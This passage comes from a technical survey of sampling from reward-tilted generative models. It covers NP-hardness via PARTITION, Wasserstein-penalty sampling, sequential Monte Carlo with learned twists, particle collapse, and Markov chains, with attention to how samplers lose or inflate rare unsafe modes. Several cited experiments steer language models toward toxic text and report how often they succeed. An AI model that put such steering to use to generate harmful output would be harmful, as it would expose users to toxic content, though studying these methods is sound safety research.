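The same holds for any d weights that have a balanced split. An unbalanced pattern has a nonzero whole-number sum, so its weight is at most e^-(d+5). There are fewer than 2^d such patterns, and 2^d is smaller than e^d, so their total weight is below e^-5, which is under 0.01. There are at least two balanced patterns, each with weight 1, so together they make up at least 2/2.01, or 99.5%, of the tilted distribution.

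Someone with a fast sampler that always came within W₂ = 1/4 of the target could solve a PARTITION puzzle by running it once, rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1, and checking whether the weights with those signs sum to zero. An output that rounds to the wrong corner is at least 1 away from the right one, so this happens in at most (1/4)² = 1/16 of cases. If a balanced split exists, the procedure finds one with probability at least 0.995 − 0.0625, or about 93%, and ten runs bring the chance of missing it below one in a hundred billion. If none exists, the sum is never zero, so the procedure never gives a false yes. With the weights (1, 2, 4), for example, the sum would nearly always be 1 or −1.

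NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program using random numbers can answer in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Every problem in NP can be translated into PARTITION, so the fast sampler would put all of NP inside BPP. Scheduling, circuit design and breaking most encryption would then have fast randomised algorithms, which few computer scientists think is possible.

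Unlike the hidden string's reward, this one is smooth and rises steadily as the sum approaches zero. But its gradient is of little use in finding the balanced pattern, because two patterns with nearly equal sums may differ in half their signs. Flipping one sign at a time can lead to a pattern where every single flip lowers the reward, while the balanced pattern is still many flips away.

### How large the numbers have to be

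Like the knapsack problem in the previous section, PARTITION is hard only when its numbers have many digits. With 100 weights no larger than 1,000, all possible sums lie between −100,000 and 100,000. A program can count how many sign patterns of the first k weights give each sum, for every k from 1 to 100. The table of counts has about 20 million entries, and the program can use it to draw exact samples of the tilted distribution one sign at a time.

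The proof therefore needs a matrix A whose entries are exponentially large in d, which Moitra and colleagues give as a caveat. They have not ruled out an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in both d and the size of A, though they think none exists.

The reward −(d + 5)(w·x)² also gives the tilt that results from measuring w·x and reading zero, when the instrument's noise is known to have variance 1/(2(d + 5)). For the weights (1, 2, 3), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the weights have thirty digits, the instrument must be accurate to all thirty, which no real instrument can achieve. So the theorem gives little reason to think that a single realistic measurement makes an image hard to reconstruct.

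### Many measurements at once

Two earlier results show that with many directions, sampling is hard even without huge numbers. *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (Bruna and Han, 2024) also starts from the uniform distribution on the corners of the cube and tilts it by −½xᵀQx, for a general matrix Q. The result is an Ising model, a physics model of magnets in which each sign is a small magnet pointing up or down and Q determines which pairs tend to align. The eigenvalues of Q measure how sharply the reward curves in different directions. Bruna and Han point out, from earlier work on Ising models, that no efficient general sampler exists once the largest and smallest eigenvalues differ by more than 2, unless NP equals RP, a class of problems with fast randomised algorithms. If the difference is below 1, their own method reduces the problem to sampling from a single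 smooth hump.

Bruna and Han proved that sampling stays hard when a narrow Gaussian bump replaces each corner, so the hardness does not depend on the corners being sharp. They also showed that, for well-behaved base models, sampling is easy when the measurements are very noisy, because the target hardly differs from the base model, and when they are precise in every direction, because the target has a single hump. The difficult cases have intermediate noise or some directions that the measurements do not cover.

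*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) relies on cryptography instead. The difficulty comes from a one-way function f, as in the left-to-right problem of the previous section. The base model produces a random string s followed by f(s), so finding a first half that matches a measured second half requires inverting f.

A diffusion model, however, also needs computable scores at every noise level. At intermediate levels, many pairs contribute to the score, and computing it might be infeasible. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by encoding each bit of f(s) as a set of closely and evenly spaced points, weighted by a bell curve. The points for a 1 are those for a 0 shifted by half the spacing. Moderate noise blurs the points into an ordinary bell curve, whose score is simple. At low noise the pairs barely overlap, so the nearest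 one determines the score. A neural network of moderate size can therefore represent all the scores accurately. Sampling without a measurement is fast, but with one it takes more than polynomial time if one-way functions exist. If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, sampling with measurements takes time exponential in their number, and no general method can improve much on rejection sampling.

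In *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, Xun, Gupta and Price (2025) examine why this example is hard. In a simplified version, the base model consists of many narrow, well-separated bumps, one for each pair, and the measurement is consistent with only one of them. A guess within distance 1/3 of the right answer identifies that bump and leaves only a Gaussian, which is easy to sample from. They conclude that the difficulty may lie entirely in finding the right region, and they give a polynomial-time sampler for base models that are well behaved near such a guess.

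Without a guess, one can aim for a weaker guarantee. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose output is close in KL to the target for a noised version of the base model. The output also satisfies a local condition with respect to the true target, which compares the slopes of the log densities. These slopes depend very little on how probability divides between two well-separated modes, so the output can satisfy the condition and still give a rare mode the wrong share.

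### Rewards that push outward

Changing the sign of the squared term makes the one-direction problem easy. With reward ½(w·x)², outputs gain by having w·x far from zero on either side. Moitra and colleagues handle this with an identity known in physics as the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform. For any number u,

exp(u²/2) = the average of exp(uz) over z drawn from a standard Gaussian.

Substituting u = w·x writes the quadratic tilt as an average over z of tilts with reward z(w·x). This reward is linear in x for each fixed z, so the shifted scores apply. The sampler first draws z, then draws x from the corresponding linear tilt.

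The first draw takes z from a density proportional to Z(z) exp(−z²/2) instead of from the Gaussian, where Z(z) is the normalising constant of the linear tilt. Since z is a single number, a program can estimate Z(z) at each point of a fine grid and draw a point with probability proportional to the estimated density. If the reward is a sum of r such squares, z has r coordinates and the size of the grid grows exponentially with r, so the method is practical only for small r.

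Estimating Z(z) by averaging weights over base samples can fail badly, as it did with the one-in-a-million mode. Moitra and colleagues raise the tilt in small steps and estimate the ratio of successive constants from samples of each intermediate tilt. The example with reward 14x can be split into 14 steps of size 1. After 11 steps the constant is only 1.06, but the unsafe mode already makes up about 6% of the samples. The last three steps multiply the constant by about 1.10, 1.24 and 1.53, which gives the correct 2.2. A few thousand samples per step are enough to measure these ratios roughly. The procedure works because the linear sampler draws new samples from each tilt, so the mode need not have appeared in earlier ones.

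A more obvious way to draw x and z together is Gibbs sampling, which updates each in turn given the other. Both updates are easy, but Moitra and colleagues show that the sampler can get stuck. Suppose the base model has two narrow bumps, one at u and one at −u. If z is positive, the next x almost certainly comes from the bump at u, which makes the next z positive too. If the reward is strong enough that z is centred at 6 with a standard deviation of 1 when x is from the bump at u, the sampler switches bumps about once in a billion rounds. The grid avoids this by comparing the total weights of positive and negative z directly.

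The trick does not work for the PARTITION reward. A weighted average of functions exp(uz), with positive weights, always has a convex, or upward-curving, logarithm. The logarithm of exp(−u²/2) curves downward, so no mixture of linear tilts can produce this function.

Upward curvature doesn't guarantee fast sampling when the reward varies in many directions. Moitra and colleagues show this with MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The number of those links is a positive quadratic function of the group labels, and tilting strongly by that number puts almost all the probability on the best divisions. A fast sampler for every positive quadratic reward would therefore solve another NP-hard problem. The numbers here are modest, so the caveat about huge entries does not apply.

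### From squares to other convex rewards

In the May 2026 paper, Moitra and colleagues extend the method to rewards r(x) = f(Ax), where A reduces x to k numbers and f is any convex function whose slope never exceeds a limit L. The simplest example is r(x) = |w·x|. Writing u for w·x,

exp(|u|) ≤ exp(u) + exp(−u) ≤ 2 exp(|u|).

The expression in the middle is a sum of two linear tilts, so tilting by it gives a mixture of two linearly tilted distributions. A program can sample from this mixture and keep each sample with probability exp(|u|)/(exp(u) + exp(−u)), which is always at least 1/2. The kept samples follow the target distribution exactly.

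For a general f, the algorithm places a net of m points over the region that Ax can reach, a ball of radius R, so that every location is within 1/(2L) of some point. At each point it takes the tangent plane to f. Because f is convex, the planes never rise above it, and the highest plane at any location is within 1 of f. Adding up the exponentials of the planes and multiplying by e gives a function that is at least exp(f) and at most e·m times exp(f). Tilting by this function gives a mixture of m linear tilts. The algorithm estimates their normalising constants, chooses one tilt at random in proportion to its total weight, and draws an output from it. It then keeps the output with a probability that corrects for how far the function exceeds exp(f). On average, it keeps at least one draw in e·m.

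The number of planes is at most (1 + 4LR)^k. With L = 2 and R = 3, this bound is 25 for a reward that depends on one feature, 625 for two, and nearly 10 million for five. The running time grows only polynomially with the output dimension d, so the output can be a large image as long as the reward depends on only a few linear features of its pixels. A neural network that scores an image for realism or harm is usually neither convex nor a function of so few linear features.

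Rejection sampling works as the last step of this efficient algorithm because the draws come from the mixture of tilts, not from the base model as they did when it was hopeless for the one-in-a-million mode. The mixture already contains a rare mode at close to the right rate, so its coverage of the target is at most em, however badly the base model covers the target.

### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

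The tilted distribution is the best compromise between high reward and closeness to the base model when KL divergence measures closeness. Moitra and colleagues note that there is often no canonical measure, and they study a penalty on the squared Wasserstein distance instead. The task is then to maximise E_q[r] − λW₂(q, p)², where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The solution is a rule for moving samples. Draw y from the base model, then move it to the point x that maximises

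r(x) − λ‖x − y‖².

Each sample moves to the point x that maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving there. If the reward is concave, meaning that it curves downward in every direction, finding x is a standard convex optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. The reward from the PARTITION proof is concave, so this applies to it too.

Solving the new problem does not solve PARTITION, because the answer does not reveal a balanced split. With weights (1, 2, 3) and λ = 1, the corner (1, 1, 1) moves to about (0.58, 0.15, −0.27). The weighted sum there is close to zero, but the coordinates are no longer all ±1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearest ±1 happens to give a balanced split in this small case, but there is no reason to expect that with many large weights.

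In the earlier two-bump example, with reward −0.15(x − 2)², the tilt cut the left bump's probability from 50% to about 11% and moved its centre only from −2 to −1.5. The Wasserstein penalty with λ = 0.15 instead moves a sample at y to the midpoint between y and 2, which is 1 + y/2. The left bump keeps its 50%, but its centre moves to 0 and its standard deviation halves from 0.7 to 0.35. About 34% of the final outputs lie within 0.35 of zero, where the base model puts less than 1% of its probability.

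So the Wasserstein method keeps each bump's probability the same but changes the outputs in it. If the base distribution described photographs of two kinds of object, many of the results might be blends that resemble neither. Unlike the tilt, the Wasserstein method can produce outputs that the base model could not.

The two methods can give a rare unsafe mode very different probabilities. Suppose the one-in-a-million mode is again at 1, everything else is at 0, and the reward is 14 on the mode and zero elsewhere. Moving a sample from 0 to the mode gains 14 in reward and incurs a penalty of λ. If λ is above 14, no sample moves and the mode keeps its probability of 10^-6, but if λ is below 14, every sample moves and all the outputs are unsafe. The tilt has no such threshold, because the 55% probability it gives the mode would change smoothly with the reward. The Wasserstein method would protect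 a developer well against a mistaken reward on distant outputs, but a slightly weaker penalty could remove all of that protection.

The two methods also differ in which rewards they can handle efficiently:

| Reward | Reweighting (KL) | Moving samples (Wasserstein) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fast | Fast |
| Negative square of one weighted sum | NP-hard with huge weights | Fast |
| Convex, depends on k numbers | Exponential in k only | Exponential in k only |
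| Positive quadratic in many directions | NP-hard | NP-hard in some cases |

For the last entry, Moitra and colleagues considered a version with a fixed limit on the Wasserstein distance and again encoded MAX-CUT in the reward.

### Scores where the base model rarely goes

These fast algorithms assume exact scores, and it is not yet known how a real network's errors affect them. Training makes the error small on average over noised samples of the training data. This is enough for ordinary sampling, because the sampler visits the same kinds of points, but a tilted sampler visits other points, where the error may be larger.

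With a linear reward, the lookups can be far from the training data. In the example with reward 14x, at the noise level σ² = 1/2, where signal and noise have equal variance factors, noised base samples cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the rare mode's noised samples cluster around 0.7. The formula uses the base score at x + 9.9, which is 14 standard deviations away from the main cluster. Training would almost never include such a point.

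The correct score there assigns about 42% of the probability to the unsafe mode when x = 0. Suppose a network has learned the common outputs perfectly but omits the unsafe mode at every noise level. Its mean squared score error on noised base samples at this level is about 5 × 10^-12, too small for an ordinary test to detect. But a tilted sampler that uses this network never produces the mode, while an exact sampler would produce it 55% of the time. A network that extrapolates differently could as easily make the sampler produce it too often. With real networks, then, a tilted sampler is least reliable on the rare modes that the tilt is supposed to enlarge.

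Bruna and Han make the same point in general terms with a bound for their own sampler. The KL divergence from the target to the output is at most the error of the starting distribution plus the accumulated squared score error. The squared score error is averaged over points that the sampler for the target visits, not over noised base samples. Bruna and Han say this need for accuracy away from the base distribution seems unavoidable in posterior sampling. Xun and colleagues prove that a bound on the average fourth power of the error is enough if the base model is log-concave, but a log-concave distribution has a single hump, so it has no separate rare mode to lose.

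Another response is to train the network at the points where the tilted sampler will evaluate it. In *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, McDonald and Bartlett (2026) do this for data made of +1s and −1s by randomly stretching and shrinking the coordinates of the training examples before adding noise. They also store the reward as an extra coordinate. Any two-valued reward, such as valid or invalid, then becomes linear in the enlarged output, so the shifted-score method applies.

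PARTITION remains hard with this method. If the extra coordinate recorded whether a pattern was balanced, exact scores for the enlarged model would make PARTITION solvable with a linear tilt, so computing those scores must be infeasible in general. The method moves the difficulty from sampling to training, where examples of valid outputs can help.

McDonald and Bartlett tested it on 4×4 Sudoku, which has only 288 valid grids, few enough to compute the exact scores for comparison. All 288 appeared in the training data. Among 3,000 valid grids produced with exact scores, each of the 288 appeared between 4 and 21 times, consistent with uniform sampling. The trained network missed one grid, produced others up to 25 times, and clearly failed the uniformity test. A uniform sampler would miss at least one grid in fewer than 1% of such experiments.

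The errors were larger on 9×9 Sudoku, which has too many solutions to list. One version of the sampler levelled off at about 60% valid grids however strong the tilt, although far more counted as valid by the reward coordinate it generated alongside each grid. Most of its outputs were within 10 of 324 bits of a valid grid. A second version reached about 90%, and its generated reward overstated the true one by 8 to 12 percentage points.

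## Many partial outputs at once: sequential Monte Carlo

To sample a tilt one token at a time, a program needs the value function V, the expected final weight of a partial output. Usually it has only an estimate, V̂. A program that follows V̂ with a single output can go wrong early and never recover. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead grows N partial outputs side by side and uses V̂ to shift its effort towards the promising ones. Statisticians call these partial outputs particles. Each step has three parts:

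1. Propagate: extend every particle by one token drawn from the base model.
2. Weight: give each particle the weight V̂(new)/V̂(old), the factor by which its new token changed its estimated value.
3. Resample: draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, so that some multiply and others vanish.

At the last token, the true weight τ replaces V̂, and the program returns one particle, drawn with probability proportional to its weight. Multiplying the weights along a particle's history cancels every intermediate V̂ and leaves only τ. Errors in V̂ therefore affect which particles survive, but not how much a finished output counts.

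For a small example, let the base model write three fair coin flips, and let the string 111 have weight 8 and every other string weight 1. Then Z is 15/8, or 1.875, and the target gives 111 a probability of 8/15, about 53%. The value is 2.75 after a first 1, 4.5 after 11, and 1 once 111 is out of reach. One run with four particles and these exact values might go as follows, counting the value of the empty string as 1:

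| Flip | Particles after propagating | Weights | Particles after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.75, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | 11, 10, 00, 01 | 1.64, 0.36, 1, 1 | 11, 11, 00, 01 |
| Third | 111, 110, 001, 010 | 1.78, 0.22, 1, 1 | 111 with probability 44% |

The run also estimates Z by multiplying the average weights from each step. Here the estimate is 1.44 × 1 × 1 = 1.44, which is too low because only one particle in four began with a 1.

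The effective sample size (ESS) measures how evenly the weight is spread across the particles. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. With N particles, it ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to N, when the weights are equal. After the first flip above, it is 3.1 out of 4. The algorithm in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) resamples only when the ESS falls below a threshold, and otherwise carries the weights forward.

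The ESS describes only the particles present. In the one-in-a-million example, a thousand ordinary draws all have weight 1, so their ESS is 1,000, the maximum, even though they miss more than half of the target.

### Learning which openings are promising

SMC is much older than language models. Lew and colleagues applied it to them in 2023, using information from at most a few tokens ahead. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) handle rewards that arrive only at the end of the text by training a network to supply V̂, which they call a twist function.

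Zhao and colleagues train the twist by raising it on openings of texts from the target and lowering it on openings that are likely under the current twisted distribution. This minimises the KL divergence from the target to the twisted distribution at every length. They chose this direction of KL, which heavily penalises giving too little weight to openings that occur under the target, hoping to avoid pruning good openings too early. When they have no exact samples from the target, they use weighted samples from SMC itself. This is circular for a rare mode, because until SMC finds the mode, it supplies no examples for training the twist to find it.

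The twist can also guide propagation. The program then draws the next token in proportion to the base probability times the twist, rather than from the base model alone. Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on a small model that writes children's stories, with the target restricted to stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Such stories are so rare that rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws to find one. Importance sampling, which weights finished base samples without resampling, generally found none. SMC with base-model propagation and a learned twist eventually sampled the target almost exactly, and twisted propagation did so with orders of magnitude fewer particles. With twisted propagation, resampling made no noticeable difference because the twist was already steering the particles toward the target.

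To judge how close a sampler is to the target, Zhao and colleagues bound log Z from both sides. SMC's estimate of Z is correct on average, whatever the twist, and the logarithm is concave, so the average log of the estimate is at most log Z. To get an upper bound, they place one exact sample from the target among the particles and keep at least one copy of it through every resampling. The average log of the estimate over these runs is at least log Z. The gap between the two averages is an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the sampler's output distribution and the target.

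This test detects the failure that the ESS missed. With a thousand draws in the one-in-a-million example and no resampling, the lower bound is about 0.007. The planted sample comes from the unsafe mode 55% of the time, which raises the upper bound to about 3.9. The true log Z is 0.79, and the wide gap between the bounds shows that something is wrong. But planting a correct sample in effect requires having already found the mode. If a tester plants one of the sampler's own outputs instead, the two averages differ by less than 0.01 and the sampler looks excellent.

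Zhao and colleagues also used log Z to compare methods on a softer target, in which each story's weight is its probability of being toxic. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, had the lower KL from output to target, at 0.98 against 1.11 for the twisted sampler. The KL from target to output, which penalises missing parts of the target, was 1.32 for PPO and 1.07 for the twisted sampler. That fits PPO's known tendency to drop modes. But neither KL would reveal the loss of a very rare mode. If a sampler produced a mode of probability 10^-4 a million times too rarely, that would add only about 0.0014 to the KL from target to output.

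### How many particles are enough

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved that the TV distance between SMC's output and the target is at most

√(H² C_act (C_χ² + 1) / N).

H is the number of steps and N is the number of particles. C_act is the largest factor by which the tilt raises the probability of any next token, and it is below 2 in the 40-bit problem.

C_χ² limits the error of V̂ by bounding, at every length, the chi-squared divergence from the correct distribution over partial outputs to the one that V̂ implies. Golowich and colleagues show that this divergence equals the average of V̂/V times the average of V/V̂, minus 1, with both averages taken over partial outputs from the target. If V̂ is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the divergence is zero. If V̂ undervalues half of the target by a factor of about six and is correct on the rest, the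 divergence is about 1. It is also about 1 if V̂ undervalues only a mode with probability 10^-4, by a factor of ten thousand, so a moderate C_χ² allows very large errors on rare modes.

The proof starts from each run's estimate of Z. If the runs were weighted by these estimates, the outputs would follow the target exactly. The error therefore comes only from the estimate's fluctuation, and the TV distance is at most the average of |estimate − Z|, divided by 2Z. Each of the H steps adds a relative fluctuation of at most about √(C_act (C_χ² + 1)/N). In the one-in-a-million example with a thousand draws, the average fluctuation gives a bound of 0.545, exactly the share of the target that the sampler misses.

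If H = 100, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, the expression under the root is 40,000/N, so 4 million particles guarantee an error of at most 0.1. To certify that an event of probability 10^-4 appears at all, the error must be below 10^-4, and the number of particles that guarantees this is about 4 × 10^12. These counts are enough even in the worst case that the assumptions allow, and far fewer particles may be enough in practice. In their experiments, Golowich and colleagues found chi-squared divergences much larger than N, where the theorem gives no guarantee, but SMC still used V̂ effectively.

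A second bound allows for occasional huge errors in V̂. At each step, it excludes the partial outputs that V̂ undervalues by more than a chosen factor and adds their probability under the target to the error. This is reasonable if one cares about typical outputs. But a badly undervalued unsafe mode becomes part of the permitted error, and adding particles does not remove it from that error unless the chosen factor is raised too.

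Much better accuracy is possible if V̂ is within a fixed factor of V for every partial output. The program keeps the result of a run with probability proportional to the run's estimate of Z, and otherwise starts again. The number of particles then grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. If the factor is 2 in the example above, an error of 10^-5 takes on the order of 100,000 particles and tens of restarts, ignoring constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. But a learned V̂ is least likely to be this accurate on the unusual openings that lead to rare modes.

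### Limits that remain with good values

Even with exact values, SMC makes errors that accumulate. Golowich and colleagues show this with a base model that flips fair coins and a tilt that doubles the weight for every 1. In the target, each bit is 1 with probability 2/3, independently of the others. SMC with ten particles produces a 1 with probability about 0.651, slightly too low, because a particle's large weight also raises the total by which the program divides all the weights. Over 10,000 bits, the expected number of 1s is about 153 too low, which is more than three standard deviations. In general, the number of particles must grow at least as fast as √H. Generating a single output token by token using the exact values, as in the 40-bit problem, introduces no error.

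The proposed fix, SMC with rejection sampling (SMC-RS), does not use the shared total. It picks an old particle at random, extends it by one token, and keeps the result with a probability proportional to V̂(new)/V̂(old). It repeats this until it has N new particles. If the value estimates V̂ are perfect, the result is exact for any N. If the chi-squared divergence is at most 1 at each of 100 steps, a million particles are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, down from 4 million. However, each particle takes about two draws per step when C_act is 2.

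With imperfect values, no fixed number of particles is enough for every length if a method chooses its particles at each step without consulting V̂ at later steps. Golowich and colleagues prove that such a method needs more than log H/(4 log log H) particles for H steps. With fewer, there are problems in which an event with probability at least 1/2 under the target has probability below H^(−1/5) in the output, even when V̂ is always within a factor of about 20 of V. The bound grows extremely slowly, reaching only 1.3 at a million steps. The upper bounds are much larger, and it is an open question how much of the gap methods could close by looking ahead.

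Zhu and Lu have a particle bound of their own. Besides the limit L on how much one step can change V̂, it assumes that V̂ is always within a factor 1 + ε of its own average one step later. SMC then reaches a TV error δ with

N = L⁶ H (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

particles. For H = 100, L = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this is about 12 million, similar to the figure from Golowich and colleagues. With ε = 0.1 it is about 10^29, so the bound is useful only if ε is at most about 1/H. Its advantage is at small errors, since it grows as 1/δ instead of 1/δ². For the event of probability 10^-4, the 12 million becomes about 1.2 × 10^10, several hundred times fewer than 4 × 10^12.

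The assumptions are harder to satisfy, though. In the 40-bit problem, one wrong bit near the end divides the true value by hundreds of billions, so L is enormous even with perfect values. The theorem of Golowich and colleagues assumes a limit only on how fast the value can rise, and 320,000 particles are enough for an error of 0.1 in the same problem.

### How resampling loses a mode

Suppose that one of N particles has entered a rare mode that V̂ does not yet distinguish, so the particle's weight is average. Each of the N draws in a resampling misses it with probability 1 − 1/N, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 37%. If the weight stays average, the probability that the mode has been lost is about 84% after ten resamplings and about 98% after a hundred. The average number of copies over all runs is still one, so the 2% of runs that keep the mode after a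 hundred resamplings average about fifty copies each.

The extra copies don't make up for the lost runs. Suppose the first token decides whether an output belongs to the one-in-a-million mode, but the reward of 14β arrives only at the last token. A thousand particles include the mode in 0.1% of runs, and one surviving copy is enough to dominate the final draw. After a hundred resamplings that carry no information about the mode, only about 0.002% of runs return it, instead of the correct 55%. As with plain draws, the estimate of Z is still correct on average over many runs, but the output distribution is not. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes this contrast for importance sampling.

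Resampling only when the ESS is low helps, because it avoids unnecessary resampling. Systematic resampling also helps, because it spaces the draws evenly and always keeps exactly one copy of a particle with average weight. But neither method protects a particle that V̂ undervalues. A V̂ trained on ordinary text may well undervalue the strange opening of a harmful reply, and SMC then drops the reply before the final reward can raise its weight.

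### Sampling error and correct answers

To test their theory, Golowich and colleagues needed a target they could sample exactly. They used the output of one small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, under one prompt as the base distribution and its output under another prompt as the target. The weight of a text is the ratio of its two probabilities, and the same ratio for a partial text gives the exact value function.

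In one experiment, both prompts asked for the same short story, but V̂ pulled the early tokens towards one of 50 other styles, such as a news article. This pull faded to nothing by the last of 64 tokens. With 32 particles, the error in SMC's output clearly rose with the error in V̂, which was measured by KL divergence because chi-squared estimates were too noisy. In another experiment, V̂ was exact and the target style varied, and the output error rose with the average amount by which the target changed the next-token probabilities. More particles reduced the error, and SMC did better than both importance sampling and Best-of-N. Output error was measured by the difference in average log-probability under the two prompts, which losing a rare mode would hardly affect.

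They next tested SMC on mathematics problems. A small Qwen2.5 model wrote the solutions, and a network trained to score partial solutions served as V̂. On Math500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, they ran SMC and Best-of-N a hundred times per problem with N = 32. At the end of each run, SMC picked its highest-scoring particle. SMC was at least as accurate as Best-of-N on the vast majority of problems, whereas earlier comparisons had shown this advantage only on average.

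The chi-squared divergence predicted sampling error but not accuracy. When Golowich and colleagues made the scores of V̂ sharper or flatter on ten of the problems, a larger divergence often went with more correct answers. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also lose some correct ones. That loss hardly matters for a mathematics problem, since one correct solution is enough. But a developer who tunes SMC for accuracy may also make it drop modes, with no record of which ones. Unsafe modes might be among those lost or among the few that remain.

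### Remedies for particle collapse

Resampling can leave only copies of one or two ancestors, a problem called particle collapse. One remedy is to choose better next states before resampling. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) applies this to a text diffusion model, which starts from a fully masked sequence and fills in the words over 50 steps. For each particle, nested SMC samples M possible next states, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and gives the particle the average weight of all M. Ordinary SMC weights each particle using a single random continuation, so its weights are much noisier.

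A variant called fully adapted nested SMC computes these averages before it resamples. If it selects a promising particle twice, the two copies can move to different next states, which preserves some variety.

As a test, the team steered the model towards toxic text, with an output's weight equal to its probability of being toxic raised to the tenth power. At roughly equal numbers of model evaluations, with four particles for the SMC methods, the shares of toxic outputs were:

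| Method | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% |
| Best-of-N | 2.2% |
| Ordinary SMC | 25% |
| Nested SMC | 39% |
| Fully adapted nested SMC | 40% |

Doubling the particles to eight helped ordinary SMC more than nesting did, raising its share to 57%. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a longer stretch of text, because early guesses about the finished text became less reliable. At 300 tokens, ordinary SMC reached 29%, nested SMC 30%, and the fully adapted variant 47%.

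A higher share of toxic outputs probably means a more accurate sample here, though that isn't always true. The target should consist mostly of toxic text, because a clearly toxic output has a weight near 1, while one with less than a 50% chance of being toxic has a weight below 0.001. Even a 40% share is therefore well below the target's. It is unclear from the results whether the toxic outputs covered many kinds of toxicity or only a few.

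Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interacting Particle Guidance for Sampling Reward-Tilted Generative Priors*, remove resampling. Their method is for models of continuous data, where particles can be moved as well as copied. At each moment, the tilt would increase the weights of some particles and reduce those of others. The method uses the positions of all the particles to compute an extra velocity for each one, so that their movement changes the density of particles by about as much as the reweighting would have. The weights then stay nearly equal. This requires solving a system of N linear equations, which takes almost no time compared with running the model.

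The first comparison used a mixture of Gaussians in 256 dimensions, where the exact answer is known. Without resampling, two existing methods ended with an effective sample size (ESS) between one and three out of 256 particles. Resampling at every step raised the ESS to 256 by definition, but the samples remained inaccurate. On one standard measure, these methods' distances from the target were 0.148 and 0.085, compared with 0.012 for interacting particle guidance.

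The collapse is clearer in a test that involved reconstructing a protein's shape from 3% of the distances between its parts. These distances don't depend on which way the protein faces, so correct samples should have random orientations, on average 126.5 degrees apart. With 16 particles, the two existing methods produced samples less than one degree apart, so all 16 were practically the same structure. The two versions of the new method gave 122 and 127 degrees.

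An orientation can change by continuous rotation, however, while separate modes have low-probability regions between them. Kalaivanan and colleagues caution that their particles may have difficulty crossing these regions when the reward influences their movement much less than the base model does. The method could then sample a rare mode about as often as the base model does, even when the tilted distribution gives that mode far more probability. They suggest changing how the tilt builds up over time, or reintroducing some reweighting and resampling.

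For text, *Sampling for Quality* (2026) keeps the resampling step, then rewrites particles with low rewards, accepting or rejecting each rewrite by a rule that preserves the target distribution. On 82 programming tasks, this method continued to improve as the number of tokens grew, while Best-of-N and a simpler SMC soon stopped improving. The rewriting step can also be used alone as a sampler, with just one output.

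## Repeated rewriting of one output: Markov chains and power sampling

A Markov chain sampler keeps one complete output and changes it repeatedly. Each change depends only on the current output and on new random numbers. Most such samplers use the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which dates from 1953. From the current output y, the program proposes a new output y′ with probability q(y′ | y). It moves to y′ with probability

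min{1, [p*(y′) q(y | y′)] / [p*(y) q(y′ | y)]}

and otherwise stays at y. The normalising constant Z cancels from the ratio, so the program needs only base probabilities and rewards.

To see why the rule works, suppose y already follows the target. The probability of being at y and then moving to y′ equals the smaller of p*(y) q(y′ | y) and p*(y′) q(y | y′). Swapping y and y′ doesn't change this value, so being at y′ and then moving to y is equally likely, and the output still follows the target after the step. If the proposals can eventually reach every output and the chain does not cycle at fixed intervals, its distribution converges to the target from any starting point. Rohatgi and colleagues apply a similar idea to partial outputs, with a chain that sometimes erases the last token instead of adding a new one.

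The mixing time is the number of steps the chain needs to come within a chosen TV distance of the target, whatever output it starts from.

### A chain in the one-in-a-million example

If each proposal is a fresh sample from the base model, the base probabilities cancel too, and the chain accepts y′ with probability min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β)}. In the running example, the unsafe mode has base probability 10^-6 and a reward of 14β. A chain outside the mode proposes an unsafe output about once in a million steps and always accepts it. Inside the mode, nearly every proposal is ordinary, and the chain accepts only one in e^14, or about 1.2 million, of them. The chain therefore takes about a million steps to reach the mode and then stays for about 1.2 million. In the long run it spends 1.2/2.2 of its time there, or 55%, which is the correct share.

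A chain of 1,000 steps is too short to estimate the share of unsafe outputs. In 99.9% of runs, the estimate is 0% if the chain starts from an ordinary output and 100% if it starts inside the mode. Getting within TV 0.01 of the target takes about 2.2 million steps, four times the 546,000 draws that rejection sampling needs for an exact output. Comparing several chains, a common check, would not help much. If 100 chains of 1,000 steps all start from base samples, there is about a 90% chance that every chain gives an estimate of 0%.

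Statisticians call the narrow passage between two such regions a bottleneck. Its severity depends on the proposals as well as the target. When each correct bit in the 40-bit problem multiplies the weight by 57, a chain that flips one random bit at a time mixes within a few hundred steps. The all-or-nothing reward gives the same chain no guidance toward the correct string.

### The model's own probability as the reward

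The best-known recent use of Markov chains on language models has no external reward at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from the power distribution, which is proportional to p(y)^α for some α above 1. Since

p(y)^α = p(y) exp((α − 1) log p(y)),

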